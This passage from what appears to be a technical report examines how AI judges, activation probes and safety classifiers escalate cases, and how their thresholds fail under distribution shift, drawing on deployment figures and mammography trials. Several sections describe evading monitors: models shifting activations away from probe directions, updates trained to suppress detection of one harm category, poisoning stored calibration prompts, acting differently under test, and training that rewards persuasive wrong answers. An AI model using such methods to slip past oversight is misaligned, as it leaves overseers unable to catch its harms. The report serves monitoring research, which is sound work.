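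A change in coverage (the share of verdicts accepted) can reveal a shift in the inputs without any labels. *Window-Based Distribution Shift Detection for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) derives a bound on coverage that holds with high probability for familiar data, and treats a breach as a sign of shift. In the example, coverage rises only from 75% to 76.5%. On a day with 1,000 cases, that is 15 more accepted verdicts, and chance alone typically moves the number by about 14. With 10,000 cases, the change would clearly exceed chance variation, but an operator could easily take it to mean that the judge had become more reliable.

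### Image classifiers on unfamiliar pictures

Much of the early evidence on how confidence behaves under shift comes from image classifiers. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) distinguish shifts that keep the same set of possible answers from shifts that bring in new classes. A classifier that tells apes from bears can still be right about a blurred photograph or an unfamiliar breed of ape, but it is bound to be wrong about a meerkat because neither answer is correct.

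Jaeger and colleagues compared confidence scores from four research fields under both kinds of shift, and the simplest score, the highest probability given to any answer, did best overall. They also criticise the usual tests for detectors of unfamiliar inputs, which credit a detector for flagging an unusual picture even if the classifier identifies it correctly, and for passing a familiar picture that the classifier gets wrong. The same criticism applies to escalation, because its purpose is to catch wrong verdicts, whether or not the input is familiar.

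The confidence score that performs best overall is not necessarily safe. *Selective Classification Under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, Peng and Sun, 2024) tested a strong image classifier on 50,000 ordinary photographs, then added either corrupted copies or 17,256 pictures of things outside the classifier's 1,000 categories. The table gives the error rate among accepted pictures, averaged over thresholds that accept no more than the most confident 10%.

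| Test pictures | Highest probability | Gap between the two highest raw scores |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.2% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary and corrupted | 4.5% | 0.2% |
| Ordinary and outside the categories | 13.1% | 1.0% |

When the test set included the new categories, raising the threshold on the highest probability eventually made the accepted answers less accurate. Among the most confident answers, the error rate rose almost to the whole test set's rate of about a third.

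The gap between the two highest raw scores held up much better, probably because a picture that fits no category often has no score well above the rest. Using this gap doesn't help a judge that chooses between two labels. The top label's probability then depends only on the gap, so both measures rank the cases identically.

Other shifts did little damage. In tests on wildlife camera photographs, 84% of the mixed set came from new locations, but the error rate in the tenth of predictions the model was most confident in was 1.4%, compared with 1.5% at the old locations. For a model that rated product reviews, adding reviews by new users raised that error rate from 1.1% to 1.9%. However, Liang and colleagues compared error rates with the same share of cases accepted, which tests only how well confidence ranks the cases. When the inputs change, a threshold fixed in advance can also accept a different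 share of cases.

A second signal could measure how unusual an input is. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) tried this with the distance between an image's internal representation and the average representation for its predicted class. The experiment used only clean images from the same source as the calibration set, and Gogulapati states that the resulting guarantee does not extend to shifted data. The 5,000 most trusted answers contained 8 errors when the score used only the spread of the probabilities, and 34 when a fitted score added distance. A novelty signal can therefore lead to more errors among the most trusted answers when the inputs haven't changed, and this experiment can't show whether it would help after a shift.

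### Guarantees that fail on new groups

The binomial bound on accepted errors assumes that future cases resemble the calibration set. In *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, Zhou and Wang (2026) measured what happens when this assumption fails. They simulated six groups of cases that differed in how common errors were and how well the score detected them. In one test, they mixed all six groups in both the calibration and test sets. In the other, they set the threshold on three groups and tested it on the remaining three. The procedure was designed so that the threshold would exceed its error limit in at most 10% of trials.

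| Error limit | Trials over the limit, groups mixed | Trials over the limit, new groups | New groups, strictest threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0% | 11% | 0% |
| 10% | 0% | 27% | 1% |
| 20% | 1% | 30% | 7% |

At the 10% limit, the system accepted an average of 64% of cases when the groups were mixed and 62% when they were new. As in the Judge A example, the operator would have seen almost the same number of escalations, even though the chance of breaking the limit rose from roughly zero with mixed groups to more than a quarter with new ones.

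The last column shows a possible fix, in which Zhou and Wang computed a separate threshold for each calibration group and used the strictest one everywhere. This prevented most breaches, but at the 10% limit the system accepted only 2% of cases. The method also gives no guarantee for a new group that is harder than any in the calibration set.

The same pattern appeared in real data, though it was weaker. One test used a detector of AI-generated images, with a threshold set on pictures from four image generators and tested on pictures from three others. With an error limit of 20%, breaches rose from none to 6% of trials. Other tests used detectors that identify faulty machines by sound, with an error limit of 40%. Testing on new types of machine raised breaches from at most 2% of trials to between 18% and 26% for three of the four scores. These audio detectors were already weak, so their results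 are little evidence of how a good judge would perform.

The breaches on images depended almost entirely on which generators were new. Three of the seven were especially hard for the detector. The threshold never broke its limit when the test included at most one of these three, broke it in 21% of trials with two, and broke it in every trial with all three. Averaging over the calibration set had hidden how badly the detector did on some generators. An operator can check for this problem in advance by leaving out one kind of case at a time, setting the threshold on the rest, and testing it on the kind left out.

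### Model judges on harder comparisons

Li and colleagues tested how JEV's confidence changes with answer style, using 500 prompts with right and wrong answers written in several styles. JEV's error ranking was 0.870 when the right answer was more elaborate, 0.839 when both answers had the same style, and 0.764 when the wrong answer was more elaborate. Among verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.9, the error rate was 1.5% when the right answer was more elaborate and 7.9% when the wrong answer was.

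JEV's confidence was still somewhat useful on the pairs with an elaborate wrong answer. At a threshold of 0.9, the system would accept 720 of these 1,500 pairs, with 57 errors. At 0.99, it would accept 354, with 5 errors. The stricter threshold would return a cascade to GPT-6's accuracy, but it would escalate 76% of the pairs instead of 52%. An operator would have to learn that the answers had changed before making this correction. A model could cause such a change by starting to write more elaborate answers, right or wrong, even if the tasks stayed the same.

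A threshold can also fail when every kind of case was in the calibration set. The 96 pairs on which Li and colleagues chose their thresholds included 64 from RewardBench and 32 from the harder JudgeBench. For a cascade from JEV to GPT-5.6, the rule that had given 0.9 with GPT-6 gave 0.7, with the following results on new pairs:

| Test pairs | Escalated | Cascade's accuracy compared with GPT-5.6 alone |
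|---|---|---|
| RewardBench (1,340) | 9.3% | +0.8 points |
| JudgeBench (270) | 28.5% | −4.8 points |

Across both sets combined, the loss is about 0.1 points, well within the rule's two-point limit. The operator would discover the problem only by checking JudgeBench separately or by moving the system to work made up mostly of similarly hard pairs. JEV was less confident on the harder pairs, and escalations tripled, but this was not enough to prevent the problem.

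More labels did not solve this problem. Li and colleagues repeatedly drew calibration pairs from the two benchmarks. When they chose the threshold by the observed loss, the loss exceeded two points in 40% to 50% of draws at every sample size. Requiring a pessimistic estimate of the loss to stay within two points cut this to about 5%. When they also set a separate threshold for each benchmark, the rate was 0.6% with 96 labels. All the draws came from one pool of cases, so the simulation understates the effect of a change in inputs.

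In another test, an old threshold transferred well. Li and colleagues applied the 0.9 threshold to the 570 pairs from their live test on two new sources. JEV was much less accurate on these pairs than before, but it was also less confident, so the cascade escalated 60% of them instead of 31.5%. The cascade was only 0.5 points less accurate than GPT-6 alone, a difference that could be due to chance. The ranking still varied a good deal between kinds of problem. The ranking score was 0.57, little better than chance, on pairs that tested whether an answer followed explicit formatting instructions, and between 0.69 and 0.81 on the other four kinds of problem from the same source.

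### Safety classifiers and activation probes

A probe can serve as a first judge that needs very little compute, since it only does a small calculation on activations the model being overseen already produces. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) trained probes on synthetic conversations to recognise situations where a mistake could do serious harm. On real conversations from other sources, the probes' average AUROC was above 0.91. This is encouraging for a first filter, but AUROC measures how well the probes separate high-stakes conversations from others, and doesn't show that a threshold chosen on the synthetic data would suit the real data.

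Other probes transfer less well. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.63 for ordinary probes trained on MATH, a collection of mathematics problems, and tested on GSM8K, another such collection. Describing each activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples raised this to 0.75. The same change made almost no difference to probes that detect unsafe content when they were trained on one dataset of conversations and tested on another (0.779, versus 0.783 for ordinary probes).

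A threshold may stop working after a model update even if the probe ranks prompts about as well as before. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) trained probes on language models to recognise harmful prompts and set each threshold to flag 1% of harmless ones. They then replaced each model with an updated version, keeping the prompts, probe and threshold the same. Across 18 comparisons, the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten and fell by at least half in one. In the worst case it rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The AUROC, which measures ranking, changed by no more than 0.0058 in any of these 11 cases.

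For example, an update that adds the same amount to every score leaves the AUROC unchanged but puts many more harmless prompts above the threshold. A monitor that escalates what it flags would then send reviewers 15 times as many harmless prompts, which wastes their time but is easy to notice. The comparison in which the rate fell is more worrying, because the probe had become more permissive and the operator would have seen only a lighter workload.

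Shire and Kim repaired these thresholds without new labels by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and moving the threshold until it again flagged 1% of them. This brought the rate back to its target in all nine comparisons in the first half of the study. However, the stored prompts need protection from tampering, because with 1,000 prompts and a 1% target, the ten highest scores determine the threshold. An attacker who replaces ten stored prompts with high-scoring harmful ones can raise the threshold above almost every prompt's score. When this was done in the experiment, the probe caught at most 1.7% of harmful prompts.

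The repair works because the old prompts still represent what users send. When the prompts change, rescoring the old ones gives no information about the new ones. Shire and Kim also cite a more dangerous failure reported by Sahoo and colleagues, in which simulated drift in the inputs to a toxicity classifier reduced its AUROC to chance while its confidence stayed high.

### Shift caused by the supervised model

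The supervised model can cause a shift even if its tasks stay the same. Suppose an agent gets 1,000 coding tasks. On 900 of them, 90% of its attempts are right, and the other 100 are beyond its ability. The judge confidently approves 80% of right attempts and 5% of wrong ones, and the rest go to the reviewer. The developer then lets the agent try each task up to 20 times and submit the first attempt that the judge confidently approves.

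| | One attempt | Up to 20 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Confident approvals | 658 | 964 |
| Wrong answers among them | 10 (1.4%) | 70 (7.3%) |
| Tasks sent to the reviewer | 342 | 36 |

The judge is as good as before on each attempt. But every attempt at an impossible task is wrong, and after 20 attempts there is a 64% chance that the judge has approved one. These tasks used to go to the reviewer, and most now end in a wrong answer that the judge confidently approved. The example assumes that the judge's verdicts on different attempts are independent. Repetition does less harm if the judge rejects the same mistake every time, and may do more if the agent can learn from each rejection.

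Training on the judge's score can go further, because it changes how often the model produces each kind of answer. A common training objective maximises the average score minus β times a measure of how far the model has moved from its original behaviour (the KL divergence). The best solution has a simple form:

new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(score/β).

A small β lets the model change more to raise its score. Suppose that at first 70% of its answers are right and score 0.95, 29% are plainly wrong and score 0.30, and 1% are wrong but persuasive and score 0.99.

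| | Right | Plainly wrong | Persuasive but wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 70% | 29% | 1% |
| β = 0.2 | 96.8% | 1.6% | 1.7% |
| β = 0.02 | 90.5% | 0% | 9.5% |
| β = 0.01 | 56.2% | 0% | 43.8% |

Mild training is very useful here because it removes most of the plainly wrong answers. Stronger training turns the small difference between 0.95 and 0.99 into a large preference for answers that the judge wrongly approves. With a threshold of 0.9, the accepted-error rate rises from 1.4% before training to 44% in the last row, while the escalation rate falls from 29% to zero. This can happen without any intention to deceive the judge, as long as the model occasionally produces wrong answers that the judge approves, for training to reinforce.

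The experimental evidence is less direct. Apart from Plesner and colleagues' training runs, in which very weak graders did harm, it comes mostly from deliberate attacks on monitors. Shire and Kim cite an attack in which a fine-tuned model learned to alter its activations along the direction that a monitor measures, so that the monitor caught fewer cases. Retraining monitors on the model's normal activations did not stop the evasion. They also cite a reinforcement learning experiment in which monitors that scored each token separately were highly vulnerable, while probes that took the maximum over tokens or used attention remained robust.

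In their own attack, Shire and Kim trained model updates to lower the probe's scores on one category of harmful prompts while otherwise staying close to a normal update. In three of five runs, this reduced detection of one of the three categories they targeted without triggering either of two routine checks. The checks measured the probe's overall AUROC and its scores on harmless prompts, which barely change when scores fall on only one kind of harmful prompt.

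These experiments show that a model can learn to get past a monitor, but they don't measure how quickly a judge's confident errors become more common when ordinary training rewards outputs the judge approves. An operator who uses the same judge to train and monitor a model should at least set the monitoring threshold using outputs from the finished model, because outputs from before training contain too few of the errors that training makes more common. Models that recognise when they are being tested may also behave differently, so calibration data from those tests may not represent ordinary use.

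### Harmless and harmful shifts

A shift does little harm if the judge's confidence falls where its accuracy does. To separate the two effects, let w be the share of cases that are new. As before, e is the old escalation rate and a the old accepted-error rate. If the judge accepts a share k of the new cases and is wrong on a share h of those it accepts, then, as a share of all cases,

change in accepted errors = w × (k × h − (1 − e) × a),

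change in escalations = w × ((1 − k) − e).

For Judge A, w = 0.1, k = 0.9 and h = 0.5, which gives 430 more accepted errors and 150 fewer escalations per 10,000 cases. The operator can see the change in escalations, but it depends only on k. The increase in accepted errors also depends on h, which nobody can observe without checking accepted verdicts.

The next table shows variations of the example that differ only in the judge's confidence. In each, the judge is wrong on 500 of the 1,000 new cases. As before, an error costs 100, a review costs 2, and the reviewer is perfect.

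| | Escalations | Accepted errors | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the change | 2,500 | 200 | 25,000 |
| Escalates 90% of new cases, 3 errors among the 100 accepted | 3,150 | 183 | 24,600 |
| Escalates 50%, 100 errors among the 500 accepted | 2,750 | 280 | 33,500 |
| Escalates 10%, 450 errors among the 900 accepted | 2,350 | 630 | 67,700 |

When the judge escalates 90% of the new cases, the change is harmless as long as reviewers can handle 26% more work. JEV's results on the two new sources were close to this, with many more escalations and almost no loss of accuracy. Its results on JudgeBench at a threshold of 0.7 were more like the third row, where escalations rise but too many errors still get through. A rise in escalations is therefore a useful warning, but it doesn't mean the system is catching enough of the errors, and the operator learns very little if escalations stay level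 or fall.

Operators can also test directly whether the cases have changed. Rabanser and Papernot recommend statistical tests that compare the features of old and new inputs, but tests of this general kind can raise many false alarms. Shire and Kim compared the probe's scores on harmless prompts before and after each update. A standard test for any difference in the distribution of scores raised an alarm on 46% of the updates that had done no damage. A check that estimated how many harmless prompts would now score above the threshold raised an alarm on only 10% of those updates, and it detected 92% of the damaging ones. The check could be this specific because Shire and Kim already knew that the stored prompts were harmless. An operator has no such labels for a new kind of case, and needs the right answers to some of the accepted cases to find out whether the judge is wrong about them.

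## Evidence from systems in use

AI developers already run low-compute first checks on live traffic and pass a small share of it to a stronger model. Their published figures show how much review this avoids and how often the checks interfere with harmless work. The figures are much weaker evidence of how many harmful cases get through, because nobody learns the right answer for most accepted cases. Breast-cancer screening also misses tumours, but doctors can count many of them because they later cause symptoms.

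### Activation probes as a first stage

Probes use little enough compute to check every conversation. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* tested cascades with a probe on Llama 3.3 70B as the weak judge and various language models as reviewers. The system ranked conversations by the probe's score, sent those nearest the median to the reviewer, and averaged the reviewer's score with the probe's. Sending 40% of conversations to a fine-tuned model with 8 billion parameters worked about as well as having that model check all of them.

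The conversations with scores nearest the median were the uncertain ones only because half of each test set was high-stakes. If 1% of real traffic is high-stakes, the median conversation is plainly harmless, and escalating the conversations nearest it would waste the reviewer's time. An operator would instead have to escalate conversations with scores near the threshold that best separates high-stakes conversations from the rest.

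With the threshold set to flag 1% of low-stakes conversations, the probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%, so neither is good enough to act alone. The probe catches many more at false-positive rates of 20% to 40%, which the paper describes as acceptable for a first filter, but at those rates at least a fifth of low-stakes conversations also go to the second stage.

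Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe Google DeepMind's work on detecting requests for help with cyberattacks. Their cascade has two thresholds on the probe's score s:

- if s ≤ τ₁, treat the prompt as harmless;
- if τ₁ < s < τ₂, ask a language model, whose verdict is final;
- if s ≥ τ₂, treat the prompt as an attack.

A cascade that combined the probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash, sending Flash about 8% of the prompts, had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. The cascade could beat Flash at roughly a fiftieth of its cost. The error bars were wide, so it is safer to conclude that the cascade was about as good as Flash and far cheaper.

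"Error" here is a weighted average in which a false alarm on ordinary traffic counts ten times as much as a missed attack, because attacks are very rare. A single number like this can't show how the cascade's errors divide between misses and false alarms. Kramár and colleagues do give separate rates for Flash and for the probe on their own:

| | Flash | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary coding prompts flagged | 0.3% | 0.7% |
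| Harmless security questions flagged | 14.1% | 6.7% |
| Short attack prompts missed | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks inside very long prompts missed | 6.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks spread over several turns missed | 13.5% | 26.3% |
| Attacks disguised by another model missed | 20.7% | 42.5% |

Flash can correct the probe's misses only when the probe's score falls between the thresholds. All these rates come from test prompts rather than live traffic, although Google drew on the findings for the probes it has since put into Gemini.

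Monitoring should add little overhead even if an operator watches for many things at once. In *GATEWATCH*, Spanioli and David (2026) ran 1,000 small classifiers on the activations of a model with 9 billion parameters, and the model kept 97% to 98% of its normal speed.

### Escalating what looks harmful

Anthropic uses a probe to help stop Claude from assisting with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the probe scores each conversation while Claude is writing and smooths the score over recent tokens so that one odd word doesn't set it off. If the score passes a threshold, a classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 also examines the conversation. The final score combines the probe's score, weighted at 0.55, with the classifier's, weighted at 0.45.

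The researchers ran this system for a month on Claude Sonnet 4.5's traffic as a shadow deployment, in which a system scores live conversations without acting on them. The probe escalated about 5.5% of the traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal, so the second stage cleared about 99% of the escalated traffic. The probe escalates so much that it would be unusable if it refused requests by itself.

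An earlier version of the system used a small language model as the first stage. This model needed a third as much compute as the second-stage model, but it checked all traffic, while the second stage checked about 10%. The first stage therefore used 77% of the total compute. Replacing it with a probe cut the total to about an eighth. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the resulting system adds about 1% extra compute.

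The probe also makes different mistakes from the Haiku classifier. On about 7,000 attempts by human testers to get harmful answers, the probe's scores correlated less with the Haiku classifier's than a second language-model classifier's scores did. Combining the probe with the Haiku classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two language-model classifiers, as one would expect if a reviewer helps less when it makes the same errors as the model it reviews.

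None of this gives a miss rate on real traffic. Anthropic instead paid people to attack the system, and in about 198,000 attempts they found one serious weakness, meaning an attack that drew detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers of the earlier cascade found five in 569,000 attempts. At that rate, 198,000 attempts would find 1.7 serious weaknesses on average, and would find one or none nearly half the time, so the new system may be no harder to break. The result also depends on who is attacking. No paid tester found an attack on the earlier cascade that worked for all eight questions, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

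### Two-stage checks on agents' actions

Anthropic's two-stage check on Claude Code also escalates on suspicion. Both stages use the same model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only the second reasons before it answers. Anthropic published error rates for the first stage alone and for the two together:

| | Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real) | Dangerous actions missed (52 real) | Data leaks missed (1,000 synthetic) |
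|---|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes nearly all the false alarms but more than doubles the misses. This follows from the design, because the second stage can release an action that the first has stopped but never sees the ones that the first let through. If the first stage misses a share m₁ of dangerous actions and the second wrongly releases a share m₂ of those it sees,

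total miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

With m₁ = 6.6% and a total miss rate of 17%, m₂ is about 11%, so the reviewer caused more of the misses than the first judge's confident errors did. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly judged that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might treat a request to tidy up a code change as permission to overwrite the change's history.

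The 17% is about nine actions out of 52, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9% to 30%. The sample also can't include dangerous actions that nobody noticed, because it consists of actions that an employee refused at the time or that somebody flagged afterwards.

In August 2026, Anthropic reported tests in which Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. The classifier's miss rate on these attacks fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave it more information about its surroundings. People's misses overlapped with the classifier's in the experiment with 1,053 planted commands, described in the first section. Testers stopped 137 of the 937 commands that the classifier blocked (15%), but only 6 of the 116 that it missed (5%). They were clicking through routine requests and weren't looking for the classifier's mistakes,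 so a careful reviewer might do much better.

OpenAI's system uses a fixed rule as its first stage. In Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues (2026), in *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight*, the coding agent works inside a sandbox, a restricted environment with limited access to files and the network. Actions that stay inside run without review, and a separate agent reviews any request to go outside. The blog post illustrates internal use with 10,000 actions:

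| | Actions |
|---|---|
| Stay inside the sandbox, no review | 9,280 |
| Reviewed and approved | 713 |
| Refused, and the agent finds a safer way | 4 |
| Refused, and the agent asks the user | 3 |

The reviewing agent caught 90.3% of synthetic cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions, and 99.3% of attacks that used planted text to make the agent run hostile code or leak data. Those rates apply only to actions that reach the reviewer. Trębacz and colleagues warn that a model hiding its intentions could do harm inside the sandbox, or make a request that looks harmless, so they recommend additional kinds of monitoring.

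### Suspicion compared with uncertainty

Kramár and colleagues' cascade escalates uncertain cases, while Anthropic's two systems escalate cases that look harmful. In terms of the earlier cost rule, Anthropic's systems accept confident "harmless" verdicts but review every "harmful" verdict, however confident.

Suppose that 100 of 10,000 actions are harmful, and a probe's scores fall into three bands:

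| Probe's score | Harmless | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 9,300 | 10 |
| Middle | 560 | 30 |
| High | 40 | 60 |

Suppose also that the reviewer wrongly releases 10% of the harmful actions it sees and wrongly blocks 5% of the harmless ones, close to the rates implied by Anthropic's figures for real actions. The results depend on which bands the operator escalates:

| | Middle and high (suspicion) | High only (suspicion) | Middle only (uncertainty) |
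|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews | 690 | 100 | 590 |
| Harmful actions let through | 19 | 46 | 13 |
| Harmless actions blocked | 30 | 2 | 68 |

All three rules let through the ten harmful actions with low scores, because the probe confidently classifies them as harmless. Escalating only the high band also lets through the 30 harmful actions in the middle band, whose scores gave some warning.

The middle band is escalated either way, so the remaining choice is how to handle actions with high scores. Blocking them without review stops all 60 harmful actions but also blocks 40 harmless ones. Sending all 100 to the reviewer releases 38 of the 40 harmless actions but also lets six harmful ones through. Anthropic's choice to use review makes sense for a coding assistant, because users would abandon a check that kept stopping their work. If one harmful action could be catastrophic, it may be better to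 block the highest-scoring actions outright.

### Breast-cancer screening

In mammography screening, an AI can score each set of breast X-rays and help decide how closely radiologists look at them. A confident error here is a cancer that the AI scored as low-risk. Some of these cancers later appear as interval cancers. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) defines interval cancers as those that screening did not detect and that doctors diagnosed before the next screening round, or within two years of the last scheduled round.

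MASAI, a Swedish trial, randomly assigned 105,934 women to AI-supported screening or to the standard method, in which two radiologists read every examination. In the AI-supported group, the AI scored each examination from 1 to 10. According to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading*, one radiologist read examinations with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The AI also gave the radiologists decision support while they read.

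*European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* reports that this cut the reading workload by 44%, and it also gives the detection rates below. The interval-cancer rates are from HealthDay (2026), and the last two rows are from RACGP, the Australian college of general practitioners.

| | AI-supported | Two readers |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
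| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 81% | 74% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

The trial met its main aim of showing that AI-supported screening did not lead to appreciably more interval cancers. The 12% reduction in interval cancers was not statistically significant. The rates correspond to about 74 more cancers found at screening but only 11 fewer interval cancers, so most of the extra cancers probably would not have appeared within two years. Doctors would have found some of them at the next screening, and others might never have caused harm. However, most of the extra cancers were small invasive tumours that had not spread to the lymph nodes, which suggests a real benefit.

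The MASAI trial is good evidence that one reader is enough for lower-scoring examinations when that reader also has AI assistance. It did not test whether an AI can safely clear examinations without a reader.

The German PRAIM study comes closer to that question. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* (Eisemann, Bunk and colleagues, 2025) followed 461,818 women at 12 sites. Radiologists chose whether to use the AI for each examination, so this was not a randomised trial. In the AI group of 260,739 women, the system tagged 59.4% of examinations as normal. Radiologists still read these, in a median of 16 seconds compared with 30 for examinations without a tag. If a radiologist passed an examination that the AI had rated highly suspicious, a "safety net" alert prompted them to look again. Radiologists saw 2,233 of these alerts,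 which led to 204 cancer diagnoses.

After adjustment for differences between the groups, radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women when they used the AI and 5.7 when they did not. With it, they also called back slightly fewer women for further tests (37.4 compared with 38.3 per 1,000).

Radiologists found 20 cancers among the 154,891 examinations in the AI group that the system had tagged as normal. Screening would have missed all 20 if nobody had read those examinations, a small loss compared with the 204 cancers found through the safety net. Eisemann and colleagues estimated that if every examination tagged as normal were cleared automatically, detection would still be 16.7% higher than without AI, and 15% fewer women would be called back.

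However, the 20 include only cancers that the AI missed and radiologists caught. In the control group, radiologists didn't see the AI's tags, and they found 25 cancers among 107,164 examinations that it had classed as normal. That is 23 per 100,000, compared with 13 per 100,000 in the AI group. The tag may have made radiologists less careful, although they referred about 5% of these examinations for discussion in both groups. The difference in cancers is also small enough that chance or differences between the women might explain it. Interval cancers could help settle the question, but the study compared the groups only on detection and recall.

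Data from Norway show why cancers found at screening are not enough for judging the AI. *Performance across different versions* compares two versions of the AI, including version 1.7, which MASAI used:

| Share of cancers with the top score of 10 | Version 1.7 | Version 2.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 87.1% | 93.5% |
| Interval cancers | 45.0% | 44.5% |

The newer version did better on cancers that radiologists had found, but no better on those that screening had missed. An operator who tested the update only on the first group would have expected an improvement on both.

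### When accepted errors come to light

An interval cancer is not always a reader's mistake. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 women with interval cancers and saw signs of cancer in only 37 (31%). The other tumours may have been invisible at the time or grown later. Slow-growing cancers can also stay hidden for more than two years. In a randomised trial like MASAI, though, these problems should affect both groups about equally, so the comparison is still fair.

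Delayed outcomes also arrive too late to warn of a sudden change. Researchers who tried Google's mammography AI at 12 sites in Britain's National Health Service found a distribution shift that required a new threshold, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. Detecting the shift from interval cancers would have meant waiting two years.

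Most AI monitoring has no such outcome at all. Suppose that a monitor is expected to let through N harmful actions in a year, and that each has a probability d of coming to light. If the misses are independent, the chance that none comes to light is about e^(−N × d), which is 5% when N × d = 3. An operator who has heard of no misses can therefore be 95% confident only that N is below 3/d:

| Chance that a miss comes to light | Upper limit on N when none is known |
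|---|---|
| 80% | about 4 |
| 10% | 30 |
| 1% | 300 |

For an AI monitor, nobody knows d, and it surely varies with the kind of harm. A team will soon notice that an agent has deleted its database, but it may never notice that the agent copied a password or put a subtle flaw in some code. A model acting to avoid detection would be more likely to take these less visible actions. A short list of known misses may therefore mean only that the harm is hard to detect, unless someone has checked a random sample of accepted cases.

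The same problem affects comparisons between monitors. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety pipeline had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions where people approved each action and 2.4% of those where the classifier did. If the pipeline flagged classifier-run sessions three times as often as the others, such harm would be slightly more common in classifier-run sessions overall. The comparison also leaves out harm that the pipeline didn't detect, whereas the Swedish MASAI results include women with interval cancers whatever score the AI gave them.

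## Finding the confident errors that were never escalated

A confident error reaches a reviewer only if the operator selects the case for a reason other than low confidence. From the accepted cases, the operator can select those where another model would probably disagree, those whose inputs look unusual, or a random sample. The operator can also pay people to look for mistakes. These methods find different errors, and only random sampling lets the operator estimate how many remain.

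### Predicting disagreement

The best escalation rule compares the judge's chance of being right with the reviewer's, whereas confidence concerns the judge alone. Noorani, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Disagreement-Guided Weak-to-Strong Routing*, derived a score that approximates this comparison without any labelled cases. They call it corrected disagreement:

score = P(the strong model's answer differs from the weak one) − P(two of the strong model's own answers differ).

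To derive it, take one question. Let t(y) be the probability that answer y is correct, and s(y) the probability that the strong model gives it. If the weak model answered w, its chance of being right is t(w), and the strong model's chance is the sum of t(y) × s(y) over all possible answers. The gain from escalating is therefore

Σ t(y)s(y) − t(w).

Nobody knows t, so the method puts s in its place:

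Σ s(y)² − s(w) = [1 − s(w)] − [1 − Σ s(y)²].

The sum Σ s(y)² is the chance that two of the strong model's answers match, so the right-hand side is the score above. This score equals the true gain when s and t are the same.

Suppose the weak model answers 12 to two problems. On the first, the strong model says 12 in 20% of runs and 15 in the other 80%. It disagrees with the weak model 80% of the time and with itself 32% of the time, so the score is the difference, 0.48. On the second, the strong model spreads its runs evenly over five answers, one of which is 12. It disagrees with both the weak model and itself 80% of the time, so the score is 0, because the strong model is only guessing.

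The correction matters less for a judge with two possible verdicts. If the strong model disagrees a fraction d of the time, the score is d(2d − 1), which is positive only when d is above 0.5 and increases with d above that point. The correction therefore doesn't change the order of the cases worth escalating.

Noorani and colleagues first compared ideal versions of several scores, estimating each probability by sampling the models many times. On three benchmarks, escalating by corrected disagreement gave higher accuracy than escalating the cases where the weak model was truly least likely to be right, at every budget up to 40% of cases. The second method uses some reviews on errors that the strong model can't fix. At very high budgets it did slightly better, because most of the fixable errors had already been escalated and corrected disagreement also escalates some cases that the weak model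 gets right and the strong model gets wrong.

Sampling the strong model on every case would take more compute than escalating everything, so the practical version predicts the score. The researchers sampled both models on training questions, counted the disagreements, and trained small predictors on the weak model's activations. In use, the system consults the strong model only on the cases it escalates. The table shows overall accuracy with 20% of cases escalated.

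| | No escalation | By the weak model's own uncertainty | By a predictor trained on right answers | By corrected disagreement | Best possible choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 38.0% | 46.8% | 46.0% | 51.3% | 57.8% |
| Database queries | 49.9% | 56.2% | 60.1% | 60.8% | 69.8% |
| Programming | 44.7% | 50.4% | 50.1% | 51.9% | 64.6% |

Corrected disagreement achieved 67% of the possible gain on mathematics, but only 36% on programming, where its lead over the other methods was small. It also beat other label-free methods on two tasks in which an agent takes a series of actions. All the weak models were small and were solving problems rather than judging answers, so an operator would have to test the method again on a judge.

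Its main limit is that it treats the strong model's answers as correct, so it misses confident errors that both models make. If both models always give the same wrong answer, the score is 0 and the case is not escalated. If the weak model is right and the strong model always gives the same wrong answer, the score is 1, so the case goes to the top of the list and the review replaces a correct verdict with a wrong one.

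### A second judge of another kind

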